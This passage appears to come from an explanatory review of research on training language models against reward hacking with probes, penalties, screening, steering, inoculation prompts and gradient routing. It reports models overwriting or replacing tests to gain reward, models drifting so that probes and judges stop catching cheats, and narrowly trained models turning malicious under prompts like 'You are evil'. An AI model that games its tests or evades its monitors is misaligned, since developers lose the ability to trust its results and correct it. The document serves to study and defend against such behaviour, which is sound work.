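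Goodfire concludes that changing behaviour was far easier for the model than changing its representations. The experiment doesn't test this, because a model gains nothing by changing its representations when the probe reads a frozen copy. The model could still have learned to write bad corrections that the frozen copy misjudged, but the rising success rate suggests this didn't happen much in 360 steps. Prasad and colleagues accept that further optimisation might change the result.

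### Penalties and screening

*Steering RL Training*, the December 2025 benchmark, ran its probe on the model being trained, Qwen3-4B, which has 4 billion weights. The model could cheat by overwriting the function that tested its code. Before training, it cheated or tried to in 0.09% of answers. It found the loophole after 80 to 100 steps, and by the end of training it cheated on 79% of test problems.

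The researchers tried using a monitor for a penalty, which subtracts a fixed amount from the reward of each flagged rollout, and for screening, which leaves flagged rollouts out of the update. In the benchmark, passing the tests earned 3 points, code in the right format earned 0.5, and the penalty was 3. The table shows the GRPO advantages for a group of four rollouts.

| Rollout | Reward without a monitor | Advantage with a penalty | Advantage with screening |
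|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and correct | 3.5 | +1 | +0.71 |
| Honest but wrong | 0.5 | −1 | −1.41 |
| Cheats and gets caught | 3.5 | −1 | None |
| Cheats and escapes | 3.5 | +1 | +0.71 |

Penalizing a cheat that the monitor catches makes the model less likely to repeat it, while screening only stops training from reinforcing it. But a penalty does more harm than screening when the monitor wrongly flags honest work, because it teaches the model to avoid good answers.

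None of the three training runs that used the probe as a penalty learned to cheat, even though the probe classified only 80% of rollouts correctly during training. For comparison, three runs used a simulated monitor that had access to the ground truth but gave the wrong verdict at random 10% of the time. One of them learned to cheat, and the average cheating rate across the three was 15%.

The size of the penalty helps explain how a 90% accurate monitor can fail. The monitor catches 90% of cheats, so the average reward for cheating is 0.5 + 3 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8. It also wrongly penalises 10% of honest attempts, so the average reward for an honest attempt that succeeds with probability s is 0.5 + 3s − 0.1 × 3. The two are equal when s is 20%, which is about how often the model solved these problems before training. Cheating could therefore earn as much reward as honest work until the model got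 better at solving them.

The researchers suggested that the probe might detect early signs of cheating, but the results for the two monitors differ by only one run. Even if half of all runs with the probe led to cheating, three runs would all finish without cheating one time in eight.

In runs that learned to cheat, the monitors' accuracy fell by about 16 points between the first ten and last ten steps, while in the other runs it changed little. The drop suggests damage to the signal but doesn't establish it, since accuracy also depends on how common cheating is. For example, a monitor that clears 95% of honest rollouts and catches 75% of cheating ones is 95% accurate when no rollout cheats and 75% accurate when all of them do.

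### Results from longer and repeated runs

An intermediate version of the research, *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, was still optimistic, reporting that the best interventions matched training without a loophole and didn't significantly increase reward hacking.

The November 2026 version, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026), repeated each set-up ten times, doubled the length of the coding runs to 400 steps, and reached a different conclusion. In most runs with a plain probe penalty, the model now learned to cheat. Models trained against a detector can come to evade it, even if the detector was highly accurate before training.

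The probes also differed. In December the researchers fitted the probe to examples of cheating in this kind of task. In November they fitted the standard probe to general examples of deception, and it caught only 51% of the cheats in a test before training. The November setup is closer to what a developer would face, because a developer has no examples of a loophole that hasn't been found yet. When Wong and colleagues fitted a probe to cheats from three earlier runs, it did suppress cheating, so the December result partly holds for a developer who already knows the cheat.

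The ranking of real and simulated monitors reversed. Simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy now matched or beat real monitors that were at least as accurate. Simulated monitors err at random, so a model can't learn which cheats they will miss. The selection argument for probe rewards is weakest when errors follow patterns, as a real monitor's do.

To measure damage to the probes separately from changes in behaviour, Wong and colleagues ran the same text through the original and trained models and compared the probe scores. On a scale from 0 to 1, the general probe's score averaged 0.24 lower on the trained models. The score from the probe fitted to known cheats fell by 0.32 in new runs, but didn't change when the researchers repeated the three runs that had supplied its examples.

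The fall in new runs matters most for the dispute because it happened even though that probe suppressed the cheating. A developer who looked only at the model's behaviour would have judged the intervention a success and might have kept trusting the probe.

No gradients passed through the probe in any of these runs. The proof that a reward can't directly teach a model to write the same text with different activations therefore offers less protection than it seems to. The penalty probably caused the drift. Wu and Tang found almost no drift when nothing rewarded a change, and Wong and colleagues found none when they used the probe only for screening.

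Screening protected the probe but didn't reliably prevent cheating. Even when the researchers used the true labels to screen out every successful cheat, four runs in ten learned to cheat. The training data still contained failed attempts to overwrite the tests and correct answers that overwrote them needlessly, and these examples sustained the habit. Stronger penalties suppressed more cheating but tended to cause more drift. With the strongest graded penalty, 40% of runs ended with the model giving useless answers.

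Fewer runs learned to cheat when the problems were easier. Without any monitor, all runs learned to cheat on the standard problems, where the model initially solved 20%. Only 60% of runs did on an easier set, where it initially solved 49%. This supports Nanda's argument that a model is less likely to defeat an intervention when it has an easier honest way to earn the reward.

### A near-perfect probe as the only reward

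*Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), a Stanford course project, gives the clearest example of a probe failing as a reward. Yeung and Ramaswamy trained a model with half a billion weights on the number game Countdown, then fitted a probe to predict from the activations whether the model's answer was correct. The probe scored a correct solution above an incorrect one 98% of the time. When they continued training with the probe's score as the only reward, the score and the model's accuracy soon diverged.

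| Training step | Average probe score | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 57% |
| 20 | 0.56 | 58% |
| 40 | 0.69 | 53% |
| 60 | 0.95 | 39% |
| 99 | 0.99 | 32% |

A developer who stopped at step 20 would have seen nothing wrong. In a second run, which started from a model not yet trained with reinforcement learning, accuracy fell from the beginning.

The probe read a separate copy of the model, but Yeung and Ramaswamy reloaded that copy from the latest weights each round, so the experiment doesn't show what would have happened with a permanently frozen copy. Its results do indicate that a probe's high accuracy on ordinary outputs is weak evidence of how it will score outputs from a model trained against it.

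Yeung and Ramaswamy also tried giving the probe less influence. In one design, they multiplied its score by the verdict of an exact answer checker, so that a wrong answer could earn at most a tenth of the full reward. In another, the model wrote eight rollouts, they used the probe to choose which four to train on, and the checker alone set the reward. Both designs avoided the collapse, but their gains in accuracy over ordinary training were too small to distinguish from chance.

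The probe was much more useful when it didn't affect training. Using it to choose the best of 16 answers raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%. As in Goodfire's experiment, much of the value came from using the probe on a model whose weights stayed fixed.

The safer training designs also depend on an exact checker, which a developer working on hidden goals or dishonesty in a model wouldn't have. Goodfire's reward multiplied several scores too, but only the probe checked whether a correction was true.

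### When the output already gives the cheating away

Using a probe as a reward makes little sense if a simple check of the output works as well. A small 2026 experiment trained a model with half a billion weights on arithmetic, using a checker with a planted bug. The bug made the checker also accept a wrong answer that appeared in the prompt as a hint. Within about five training steps, the model stopped calculating and copied the hint every time.

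A probe could separate copied answers from honest ones almost perfectly, but a program that compared the answer with the hint made no errors and didn't need to read activations. Before the model began to write, when a warning would have been most useful, the probe did barely better than chance.

The experimenter then required answers to show several steps of working, hoping to produce a disguised cheat that only a probe could catch. The model learned to do the arithmetic honestly instead. The experiment used a single toy task with one run of each version, so it can't show that disguised cheating is rare in larger models. It does suggest that tasks with exact answers are poorly suited to testing the benefits of probes.

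Hallucination is a better case, because checking facts takes a lot of work. Prasad and colleagues asked Gemma to choose among 256 drafts by grading its own corrections in words. Its choices succeeded nearly 15 percentage points less often than the probes' choices. The activations contained information that was missing from Gemma's written grades.

### Comparing the designs

The results fit the ranking of designs described earlier.

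| Design | What happened to the signal |
|---|---|
| Gradients pass through the probe | In earlier research, models shifted the activations that the probe read |
| Score as a penalty, probe on the model in training | The score for the same text fell by 0.24 on average |
| Probe on the model in training, used only for screening | No drift, but some runs still cheated |
| Score as the only reward, copy reloaded each round | The score rose to 0.99 while accuracy fell to 32% |
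| Score as part of the reward, frozen copy | The probes still chose good corrections on the trained model |

These experiments can't isolate the effect of the frozen copy, because the models, tasks and rewards also differed. Wong and colleagues also tested a hallucination probe, on a model writing short biographies. Their best version of the probe reduced reward hacking by only 9 percentage points, while their best text judge reduced it by 86. The probe read the model being trained, which might explain why it did so much worse than Goodfire's. But the biography reward also gave double weight to the amount of detail, which rewarded inventing facts, and Goodfire's training had no such incentive.

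Retraining the probe during the run is the least tested design. In the comments on *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, a reader questioned Nanda's opposition to it. The reader argued that if a model has once moved a concept to a form that a new probe can read, it will probably do so again, so each retraining is no riskier than the first. Nanda replied that enough repetitions will make probes useless.

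Even if the reader is right about each gamble, the risk grows with repetition. Suppose every round has a 5% chance of producing a representation that no probe of that kind can read. After 20 rounds, the chance of this happening at least once is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Whether the design is usable depends on the real chance per round, which nobody knows.

### Training with one set of tools and testing with another

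Goodfire proposed separating training tools from testing tools, and its hallucination experiment did this to a modest extent. The retraction and correction probes supplied the reward, while the localization and classification probes were left out of the reward and remained useful as monitors. But all four probes were of a similar type and were trained on Gemini's labels, and the frozen copy protected all of them.

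Wong and colleagues found that training against one language model used as a judge also made other judges less accurate. In three such runs, the accuracy of the judge used in training fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three judges not used in training fell by 34%, 33% and 30%. The estimates are imprecise, but a developer who trained with one of these judges and tested with another would have had much less protection than expected.

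In the earlier example of detectors A and B, if training on A leaves B unaffected, 14% of the models that pass B are misaligned. If hiding from A also hides three quarters of the misaligned models from B, the figure rises to 31%. Three quarters is roughly the proportion of cases in which damage spread between the judges.

Damage to probes was more local. After training against a probe on layer 22 of the model's 36 layers, the readings also fell at layer 18, but not at layers 9, 27 or 35. A developer might therefore keep a working test by placing a second probe far from the first. But all the layers process the same text, so probes at every layer could misclassify the same cheats for reasons other than drift.

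The most promising way to divide the tools between training and testing would be to apply them to different activations. Training could use a probe on a frozen copy of the model, which responds only to the text, while testing could use the trained model's own activations. The reward would then not directly favor changes to the activations used for testing. Ordinary reinforcement learning can still change them as a side effect, so the developer would need to check the test on models with known flaws.

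### An experiment that could settle the dispute

Researchers could answer many of the questions that Nanda lists in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* with one large auditing game. For example, he asks whether training against a probe breaks activation oracles and whether a new probe works on the finished model.

The organisers would train many copies of a model on tasks that encourage a known flaw, such as a hidden habit of cheating. One group would train on behaviour alone. The others would also train with a probe. One would use the probe's gradients, one would use its readings of the model in training as a reward, one would use its readings of a frozen copy as a reward, and one would retrain the probe regularly. Training would continue well past the point where the probe stopped firing, because the Stanford model looked healthy at step 20.

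Auditors who didn't know which group a model came from would then look for the flaw using tools kept out of training, including new probes, SAEs and activation oracles. The organisers would measure the flaw directly, in situations the models had never seen. The main result would be the share of flawed models among those that pass the audit. For the group trained on behaviour, the organisers would also discard the models that the original probe caught, because supporters of held-out tests would use the probe that way.

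If training with a probe left fewer flawed models than discarding did, Goodfire and Nanda would have a strong case for using that design on similar flaws. If it left more, Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz would be right that the probe was more useful as a test. Results might also differ between designs, in which case a ban on all of them would be too broad.

The experiment is feasible on small models. By the usual statistical standards, it takes about 58 flawed models per group to distinguish auditors who catch 75% of them from auditors who catch 50%. Five groups would need 290 flawed models, plus extra runs to replace any models that never develop the flaw. Wong and colleagues carried out 670 training runs for their paper, at 8 to 12 GPU-hours each.

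## Can training be steered towards some lessons in the data and not others?

Rewards and penalties act on behaviour that a model already shows. A developer might prefer to decide beforehand which lessons the model takes from its data. This is difficult because one example usually teaches several things. A preferred answer may be more accurate than the rejected one but also longer, more flattering and full of bold type, and the label doesn't record which difference made it preferred.

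Bhalla and colleagues found a serious case in Dolci, an open dataset of about 260,000 preference pairs. Some pairs favour answers that comply with harmful requests, and models refused such requests less often after training on these pairs. The researchers had predicted this change by comparing SAE features in the preferred and rejected answers. Across groups of features, their predictions explained about 90% of the variation in what training changed, but only 58% for effects tied to particular kinds of prompt.

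### Treating the reward as a sum of concepts

Developers usually train a model to earn reward while penalising it for drifting from the starting model:

objective = average reward − b × drift

The drift is the average, over the model's answers, of the logarithm of each answer's new probability divided by its starting probability. The number b sets how much drift costs. The best possible model multiplies each starting probability by an exponential of the reward r, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1:

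new probability = starting probability × exp(r ÷ b) ÷ Z

Here Z is the total before rescaling. If we call this model p\*, we can rewrite the objective as b × ln Z − b × (drift from p\*). The first term is the same for every model. Drift is never negative, and it is zero only when two models give identical probabilities, so no model scores higher than p\*.

If the reward is a sum of scores for separate concepts, its exponential is a product, so each concept multiplies the probabilities by its own factor. Bhalla and colleagues propose dividing out the factor for an unwanted concept, which they call explaining the concept away.

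Suppose a user makes a mistake and asks the model to confirm it. The model can correct the user or agree. The raters reward both accuracy and flattery, and b is 1.

| | Corrects the user | Agrees with the user |
|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 80% | 20% |
| Accuracy score | 1 | 0 |
| Flattery score | 0 | 2 |
| After training on both scores | 60% | 40% |
| After subtracting the flattery score | 92% | 8% |

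With both scores, the products are 0.8 × e¹ = 2.17 and 0.2 × e² = 1.48, so training makes the model less likely to correct the user. Without the flattery score, the second product falls to 0.2, so training makes the model more accurate.

A developer can get the same result without changing the data by supplying the flattery through a prompt during training. Suppose the prompt asks the model to agree with users and multiplies the odds of agreement by e², so that the untrained model agrees 65% of the time. The training examples still have a 60–40 split in favour of correction, so the model only has to learn the accuracy factor. Once the developer removes the prompt, the model corrects the user 92% of the time.

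If the prompt multiplied the odds by only e, the model would finish at 80%, no better than it started. If it multiplied them by e³, the model would finish at 97%, because training would have taught it to resist flattery that the data never contained.

This assumes that the concepts are statistically independent. Suppose the flattery detector also reacts to kindness and gives the polite correction a score of 1. Subtracting its scores leaves both answers with a reward of 0, so the model learns nothing about accuracy.

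### Four methods and a test with planted traits

Bhalla and colleagues show that four existing methods carry out this idea at different points in training.

| Method | What the developer does during training | What happens to the unwanted concept |
|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Removes or downweights examples, or single words, whose label the concept explains | The data stops favouring it |
| Inoculation prompting | Adds a prompt that asks for the concept | The prompt supplies it |
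| Steering | Adds the concept's direction to the activations | The added direction supplies it |
| Reward correction | Subtracts the concept's score from the reward | The reward stops favouring it |

Developers can also strengthen a wanted concept by reversing the sign of the steering or the correction.

To test the methods, the researchers planted traits in Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta with 8 billion weights. The traits were cheerfulness, formality, overconfidence, avoidance of conflict, and a habit of using the word "goblin" in explanations. For each trait, they rewrote about 5% of the answers in the fine-tuning data to show it. They then replaced about 5% of the preference pairs with pairs in which only the preferred answer had the trait. They altered both stages because preference tuning can hardly amplify a behaviour that the model never shows.

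After training on the altered data, the model mentioned goblins in about half of its answers to benchmark questions. The four methods reduced the planted traits substantially, though by different amounts. Filtering single words worked less well for traits such as formality, which affect a whole answer.

This was an easy test, because the researchers knew what they had planted and could generate clean examples of it. Even so, a direction that detected a trait well didn't always control it. The direction for conflict avoidance detected the trait almost perfectly, but steering with it produced an average trait score of only 0.18 out of 2.

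### Results on real preference data

The researchers tried to stop Llama-3.1-8B from learning Dolci's heavy formatting. They counted bold text, dashes, emoji, horizontal rules and tables, and targeted one of these at a time. Word filtering and reward correction best restored the rates from before preference tuning, and generally preserved the model's other abilities. But targeting one kind of formatting usually reduced the others too. A linear probe for a single kind acted more like a probe for style in general. SAE features affected the other kinds less but also removed less of the targeted kind, perhaps because the SAE had split that kind into several narrower features.

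Bhalla and colleagues compared how the methods affected refusals of harmful requests in four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Only reward correction fairly consistently increased these refusals without making the models refuse harmless requests. Inoculation prompts gave no consistent improvement. Reward correction can also push a behaviour further than the data does, because the developer can strengthen the correction, whereas filtering can only prevent the model from learning the behaviour.

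Steering towards refusal during training reduced the direction's later influence on whether the model refused. A direction that the researchers recomputed from the trained model was also weaker. They suggest that the data favoured less refusal, so training could reduce the loss by counteracting a fixed change at one layer. Adding the refusal direction only while the model processed the rejected answers worked better.

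The methods did worst on behaviours that depended on the prompt. The model learned from Dolci to flatter users who proposed speculative physics, write questionable fan fiction, recognise benchmark questions and invent links to resources on sensitive subjects. The best intervention reduced all four on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant. Even after the researchers filtered out the fan fiction examples, preference tuning still amplified that behaviour. They found many more such examples in the fine-tuning data, so other preference pairs may have reinforced a behaviour the model already had.

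Strengthening a trait was easier. As the reward correction increased, the model became steadily more playful, and its benchmark scores fell roughly in proportion. Based on these results, the framework is a reasonable guide for traits with a clean direction and plenty of examples, but most safety problems fit this description less well.

### Prompts that ask for the trait

Inoculation prompting is the easiest of the four methods to apply, since it needs no access to activations. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested it on a model learning from answers that were both playful and brief. When the training prompts asked for brevity, the model learned almost none of it, but still became almost as playful as it would have otherwise. In some other cases, the prompt pushed a trait below its starting level, as expected from the e³ example.

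The arithmetic also explains why a prompt fails if it doesn't produce the trait in the untrained model. The weights still have to learn the whole trait. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that prompts often failed in this way in experiments on emergent misalignment, where narrow training makes a model broadly malicious. The untrained model may have refused to follow them. The researchers tried ten rewordings before settling on one that told the model to play a villainous adviser.

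A model can also learn the trait and associate it with the prompt. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, trained models on insecure code while telling them to be malicious. The models behaved well under ordinary prompts, but "You are evil" easily brought out malicious behavior. Prompts about writing code, even secure code, also brought it out. A developer who tested only ordinary prompts would miss this. The framework can correctly predict how a model behaves without the training prompt even if the unwanted trait is stored in the model's weights.

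### Removing a concept while the model trains

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes a concept instead of supplying it. The developer finds the concept's direction and ablates it from the activations throughout fine-tuning, but not afterwards. Later layers can't use the direction while it is ablated, so writing along it doesn't lower the loss. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish this from their own method, which changes how much the concept contributes to the reward.

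In the earlier network whose output was w₁ + w₂, holding w₁ at 0 made training change only w₂. Concept ablation relies on the same effect. If w₁ stands for general malice and w₂ for giving bad medical advice, training on bad medical advice teaches only the narrow lesson, and w₁ is still 0 when the developer stops holding it there. But the ablation achieves nothing if w₂ is just another way of representing malice.

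Nanda, one of Casademunt's co-authors, has said that this kind of intervention worked somewhat against emergent misalignment. Removing the shortcut direction helped one of Wu and Tang's models only modestly, perhaps because cheating itself earned the reward in their tasks, so the model had less of a harmless alternative to learn.

### Working back from structure to data

Patterning, the method that Wang and Murfet used to shape networks through their training data, rests on a matrix χ. Each entry records how strongly one internal structure responds when one kind of data becomes slightly more common:

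change in structure = χ × change in data

Solving this equation gives the smallest change to the data that should produce the desired structure. Suppose an extra unit of data A strengthens structure 1 by 2 and doesn't affect structure 2, while an extra unit of data B strengthens both by 1. To strengthen structure 2 by 1 without changing structure 1, the developer adds one unit of B and removes half a unit of A.

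The language model had 3 million parameters. Giving no weight to the tokens associated with the induction circuit during training almost entirely prevented the circuit from forming. Giving those tokens four times their normal weight made it form sooner, often with three of the components that continue repeated sequences instead of the usual one or two.

In the parentheses task, Wang and Murfet wanted to control whether a network learned to check nesting or only to count each kind of parenthesis. According to the theory they used, when two solutions fit the data equally well, training favours the one whose weights have more room to vary. They therefore looked for examples that would reduce this room for one solution but not the other. They trained 100 networks on each dataset and tested them on sequences where only the nesting rule gives the right answer.

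| Training data | Average accuracy on those sequences |
|---|---|
| Original | 31% |
| With extra sequences meant to discourage nesting | 0.4% |
| With extra sequences meant to discourage counting | 50% |

Wang and Murfet predicted that the sequences in the last row would work by tightening the constraints on counting, but the sequences worked by loosening the constraints on nesting. The equation is exact only for tiny changes in the data, and these changes were large. This kind of error did no harm in a puzzle with two known solutions, but it would be hard to notice in a large model whose possible solutions nobody has listed.

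### Gradient routing

When a developer stops a network from learning a lesson in one place, the network tends to learn it in other weights. With gradient routing, the developer chooses which part of the network learns the lesson and can later delete that part. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) does this by multiplying the gradients by a mask that depends on the training example. A mask of 1 lets the example change a weight as usual, and a mask of 0 prevents it. The mask doesn't alter the network's forward calculation.

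Suppose a network's output is the sum of two weights, r and f, which both start at 0. An output of 1 means the network has fully learned an unwanted behaviour. Each training step adds half the difference between 1 and the output to every weight the example may change. An example the detector flags may change only f, which rises to 0.5. An example the detector misses then adds 0.25 to both weights, and the output reaches 1. Deleting f leaves r at 0.25, so the network keeps a quarter of the behaviour. If the developer had instead discarded the flagged example and trained a network with only r, the missed examples would eventually have raised r close to 1.

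Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. Once training on flagged examples has built the relevant features in one part of the model, similar unflagged examples use those features too, which leaves less error for other weights to correct. In a model with 303 million weights, the researchers routed only the word "California" to a single activation. Afterwards, that activation was also associated with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which had not been routed.

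They then routed 20 words related to virology to a small set of neurons in a model with 700 million weights. Deleting those neurons damaged the model's predictions of ordinary text more than those of virology text. A little fine-tuning repaired most of the general damage. After retraining on two virology examples, the loss on virology text was still 0.18 above its original level, compared with 0.03 for ordinary text.

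Two later projects tested the method on larger sets of knowledge. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on stories in English and Spanish, then removed its knowledge of Spanish. They had left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled, and the remaining weights learned only as much from them as ordinary training would from about 965,000 tokens, a leakage of under 1%. The leakage shrank as the models grew from 8 to 64 million weights. In a test on Wikipedia articles, removing biology required about 5% extra computation.

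In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 5 billion weights. They gave virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language a removable module each. With complete labels, deleting a module worked about as well as never training on the subject. With half the labels missing, deletion worked better than data filtering. An 800-million-weight model predicted text on the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, compared with 85% for filtering. They trained their largest models only once, and they don't know whether instruction tuning or reinforcement learning would erode the separation.

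### Routing reward hacking

Removing a habit of cheating is different from removing a school subject, because a model can develop the habit during training. Cloud and colleagues made a first attempt at removing such a habit, using an agent on a 5-by-5 grid that was supposed to reach a diamond and avoid a ghost. The agent could tell which squares its supervisor could check. With ordinary rewards, it learned to avoid the ghost where the supervisor could check and to head for a nearby ghost elsewhere. Routing let the researchers delete the part of the agent that sought ghosts. With 5% of squares under supervision, the remaining agent did about as well as the alternatives did with 30%.

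In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to language models. They add two sets of neurons to every layer, one to keep and one to delete. If a monitor flags a rollout, that rollout updates only the neurons to be deleted, at double strength. Other rollouts update both sets. The monitor never changes a rollout's reward.

They tested this on Qwen3-8B, using a version of the number game Countdown in which the model returns its solution and the code that checks it. The model could replace the test with one that always passes, remove the rule against reusing numbers, or substitute an easier problem. The monitor detected only replaced tests.

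| Training method | Reward hacking afterwards |
|---|---|
| No intervention | Replaced the test in most rollouts |
| Penalty for flagged rollouts | Never replaced the test, but removed the rule in about 26% of rollouts |
| Extra neurons without routing | About 22% of rollouts |
| Routing, before deletion | Replaced the test in up to 38% of rollouts |
| Routing, after deletion | Almost none of any kind |

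A developer who relied on the monitor would have concluded that the penalised model didn't cheat. The routed model also solved about 16 percentage points more problems than the starting model. Inoculation prompting and preventive steering (a method from research on persona vectors) reduced hacking but didn't eliminate it.

Ward and colleagues think the model never adopted the undetected hacks because it was already earning full reward by replacing the test and had little to gain from finding another hack. That can't be the whole explanation, because in some smaller experiments the model used undetected hacks throughout training and deletion still removed most of them, perhaps through absorption.

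The largest test used supervised fine-tuning to train a 32-billion-weight model on another model's coding sessions. The researchers labelled only a fifth of the sessions that contained hacks. After training, the routed model never cheated when prompted to, while a model trained only on honest sessions cheated in about 30% of tasks. Without that prompt, routing had no clear advantage. Each method had only one training run, so the size of these differences is uncertain.

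Routing can also fail if the full model learns to cheat every time, because training then has no honest solutions to reinforce. Useful skills can end up in the neurons that the developer deletes. And the neurons that the developer keeps will learn the undetected cheats if these have little in common with the detected ones.

### Whether these methods avoid the pressure on the detector

Ordinary penalties select for cheats that the detector misses. Filtering can do the same in reinforcement learning, because the model generates its own training data. In six toy tasks, Ward and colleagues found that models trained with either method switched almost entirely to undetectable cheats. Filtering a fixed dataset is safer because the data can't adapt to the detector, though the model can still learn from examples the detector misses.

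Reward correction puts a detector's score directly into the reward, so it doesn't generally avoid the problems of training against a detector. It is relatively safe in preference tuning if a frozen copy of the model scores a fixed set of answers, because the scores then can't change during training. Subtracting a probe's score from the reward for each new rollout is riskier, because this penalty made probes drift in experiments by Wong and colleagues.

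Prompts and steering don't reward a model for evading a detector, but they can still damage an interpretability tool, as the weakened refusal direction shows. Patterning doesn't reward evasion within a run either. A developer who kept adjusting the data until an internal measure looked right would select to some extent for models that evade that measure, though much less than a reward applied at every step would.

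Gradient routing has the best evidence that it avoids the pressure. In the toy tasks, the full model learned to cheat but never learned which cheats the monitor could detect. The evidence is still narrow, because Ward and colleagues used simple rules as monitors and chose tasks in which penalties were known to fail. None of their monitors read activations, though a probe could serve as the monitor. In the toy tasks, they also applied some penalties to the version of the model they meant to keep, so the monitor slightly influenced that version's rewards.

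The clearest test for failure at scale would be long reinforcement learning runs with a realistic monitor, such as a probe or another language model, on tasks where researchers can count every cheat independently. Routing would have failed if undetected cheating remained common after deletion, or if deleting the neurons removed more useful skills as models grew larger. For prompts and steering, the warning sign would be a trait that stays hidden in ordinary use but returns under related prompts. Researchers should also give each model a further round of ordinary training. If the behaviour came back much faster than it developed in a model that never learned it, the original training had hidden the lesson without removing it.

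## How well do methods without gradient training control models?

Steering and weight editing, unlike gradient routing, change a model without first training it for the purpose. The best steering methods now beat small fine-tuning runs at getting a topic or trait into a model's text, but they disturb the rest of the text more than a written instruction does. Weight edits often stop working if the model is trained further.

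### Blocking a shortcut or withholding credit for it

Wu and Tang compared changing a model's activations with changing its rewards on the same task, though they made both changes during training. They tested Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, which earned 0.5 points for code that compiled and 3 more for passing every test. The models could also rewrite the tests.

Without intervention, both models went through the same three phases in all five repetitions. For about ten steps, they rewrote the tests but added test cases that their own solutions failed. They then attempted legitimate solutions until about step 25. Because these rarely succeeded, the models went back to rewriting the tests, this time so that the tests always printed a success message. When Wu and Tang limited how many correct rollouts could count towards each update, the models went back to cheating sooner. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini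 never went back to it. This fits Nanda's easiest-path argument.

Wu and Tang used the shortcut direction from their 60 sentence pairs in three ways. Suppression removed the direction from the activations in several layers while the model wrote its rollouts. The two credit methods left the activations alone and lowered the reward of any rollout whose shortcut score was above its group's average. If z is the distance above average in standard deviations, the adjusted rewards were:

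subtraction: reward − 2z

scaling: reward × (1 − 2s), where s = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The table shows how often the trained models hacked when they could rewrite the tests, and how many problems they solved when they couldn't.

| Training | Phi-4-mini hacked | Phi-4-mini solved | Llama-3.2-3B hacked | Llama-3.2-3B solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Suppression | 72.3% | 6.1% | 53.4% | 3.0% |
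| Subtraction | 64.8% | 4.2% | 47.8% | 3.0% |
| Scaling | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |
| No loophole during training | 2.5% | 15.2% | 1.9% | 6.8% |

Scaling may have worked best because it can reduce the reward for a successful cheat below the reward for an honest failure. A successful cheat earns 3.5, and an honest attempt that compiles but fails earns 0.5. If the cheat's shortcut score is one standard deviation above average, subtraction reduces its reward to 1.5, which is still more than the honest failure earns. Scaling multiplies the 3.5 by −0.46, which gives −1.6. If the constant in the scaling formula were 1 instead of 2, the cheat would still earn 0.94. In the experiment, raising that constant from 1 to 2 lowered Phi-4-mini's hacking rate from 84.0% to 24.9%.

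Suppression didn't lower the reward for cheating. Wu and Tang say it was less effective because it wasn't part of the gradient update, so training could adjust the weights to bypass the blocked direction.

The study therefore doesn't test steering of a finished model. Wu and Tang also don't say whether suppression stayed on when they evaluated the trained models. If it was off, the 72.3% measures what the weights learned while the direction was blocked. If it was on, Phi-4-mini learned to cheat despite the suppression. Anyone repeating the experiment would also need to know where the shortcut score was read. Wu and Tang write that they read it at the last token of the prompt, but that would give every rollout in a group the same score.

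### Steering a model that already cheats

*Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) comes closer to the missing test. The paper prepared a monitor on a base model and used it to steer an updated version that hacked its rewards. On 64 programming problems, moderate steering reduced detected hacking to zero. The model still solved the 12 problems it had solved without steering, plus two more. Steering in the opposite direction increased hacking.

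This is good evidence that steering can suppress a habit of cheating without retraining, and that a monitor can remain useful after the model changes. But the test had only 64 problems, and a model that cheats on 4% of problems would have about a 7% chance of not cheating on any of them. The steered model also failed most of the problems, and steering can't teach it to solve problems beyond its ability.

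Stronger steering tends to damage a model's answers. A gated method did best at high strengths, keeping more correct answers than steering with a probe or a difference of means. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) suggests that capping might also disturb a model less than adding a direction to every token.

### Persona vectors

Persona vectors are directions for character traits such as sycophancy. Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced them in 2025 in research connected with Anthropic. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) describes the procedure for finding one. A language model writes 20 questions that might bring out the trait, five instructions to show it and five to do the opposite. Pairing each question with each instruction gives 100 prompts for the trait and 100 for its opposite, and the model under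 study answers each prompt ten times. A judge discards incoherent answers and those that don't follow the instruction. The persona vector is the difference of means between the two groups of remaining answers.

Developers can control a trait without gradient training by subtracting its vector whenever the finished model runs. They can also add the vector only during fine-tuning to keep the weights from learning the trait, but this method, called preventative steering, still involves gradient training.

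*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo et al., 2026) tested both methods on three models with 7 to 14 billion weights. Fine-tuning on data that showed sycophancy or hallucination raised the trait scores from 4–34% to 89–100%.

| Model | Sycophancy with the strongest preventative steering | Hallucination with the strongest preventative steering |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8% | 77.3% |
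| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.9% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.4% | 70.0% |

Subtracting the vector from finished models lowered every trait score to below 6%. The answers stayed coherent except in one case, hallucination in Llama, where the coherence score fell to 40% at the highest strength.

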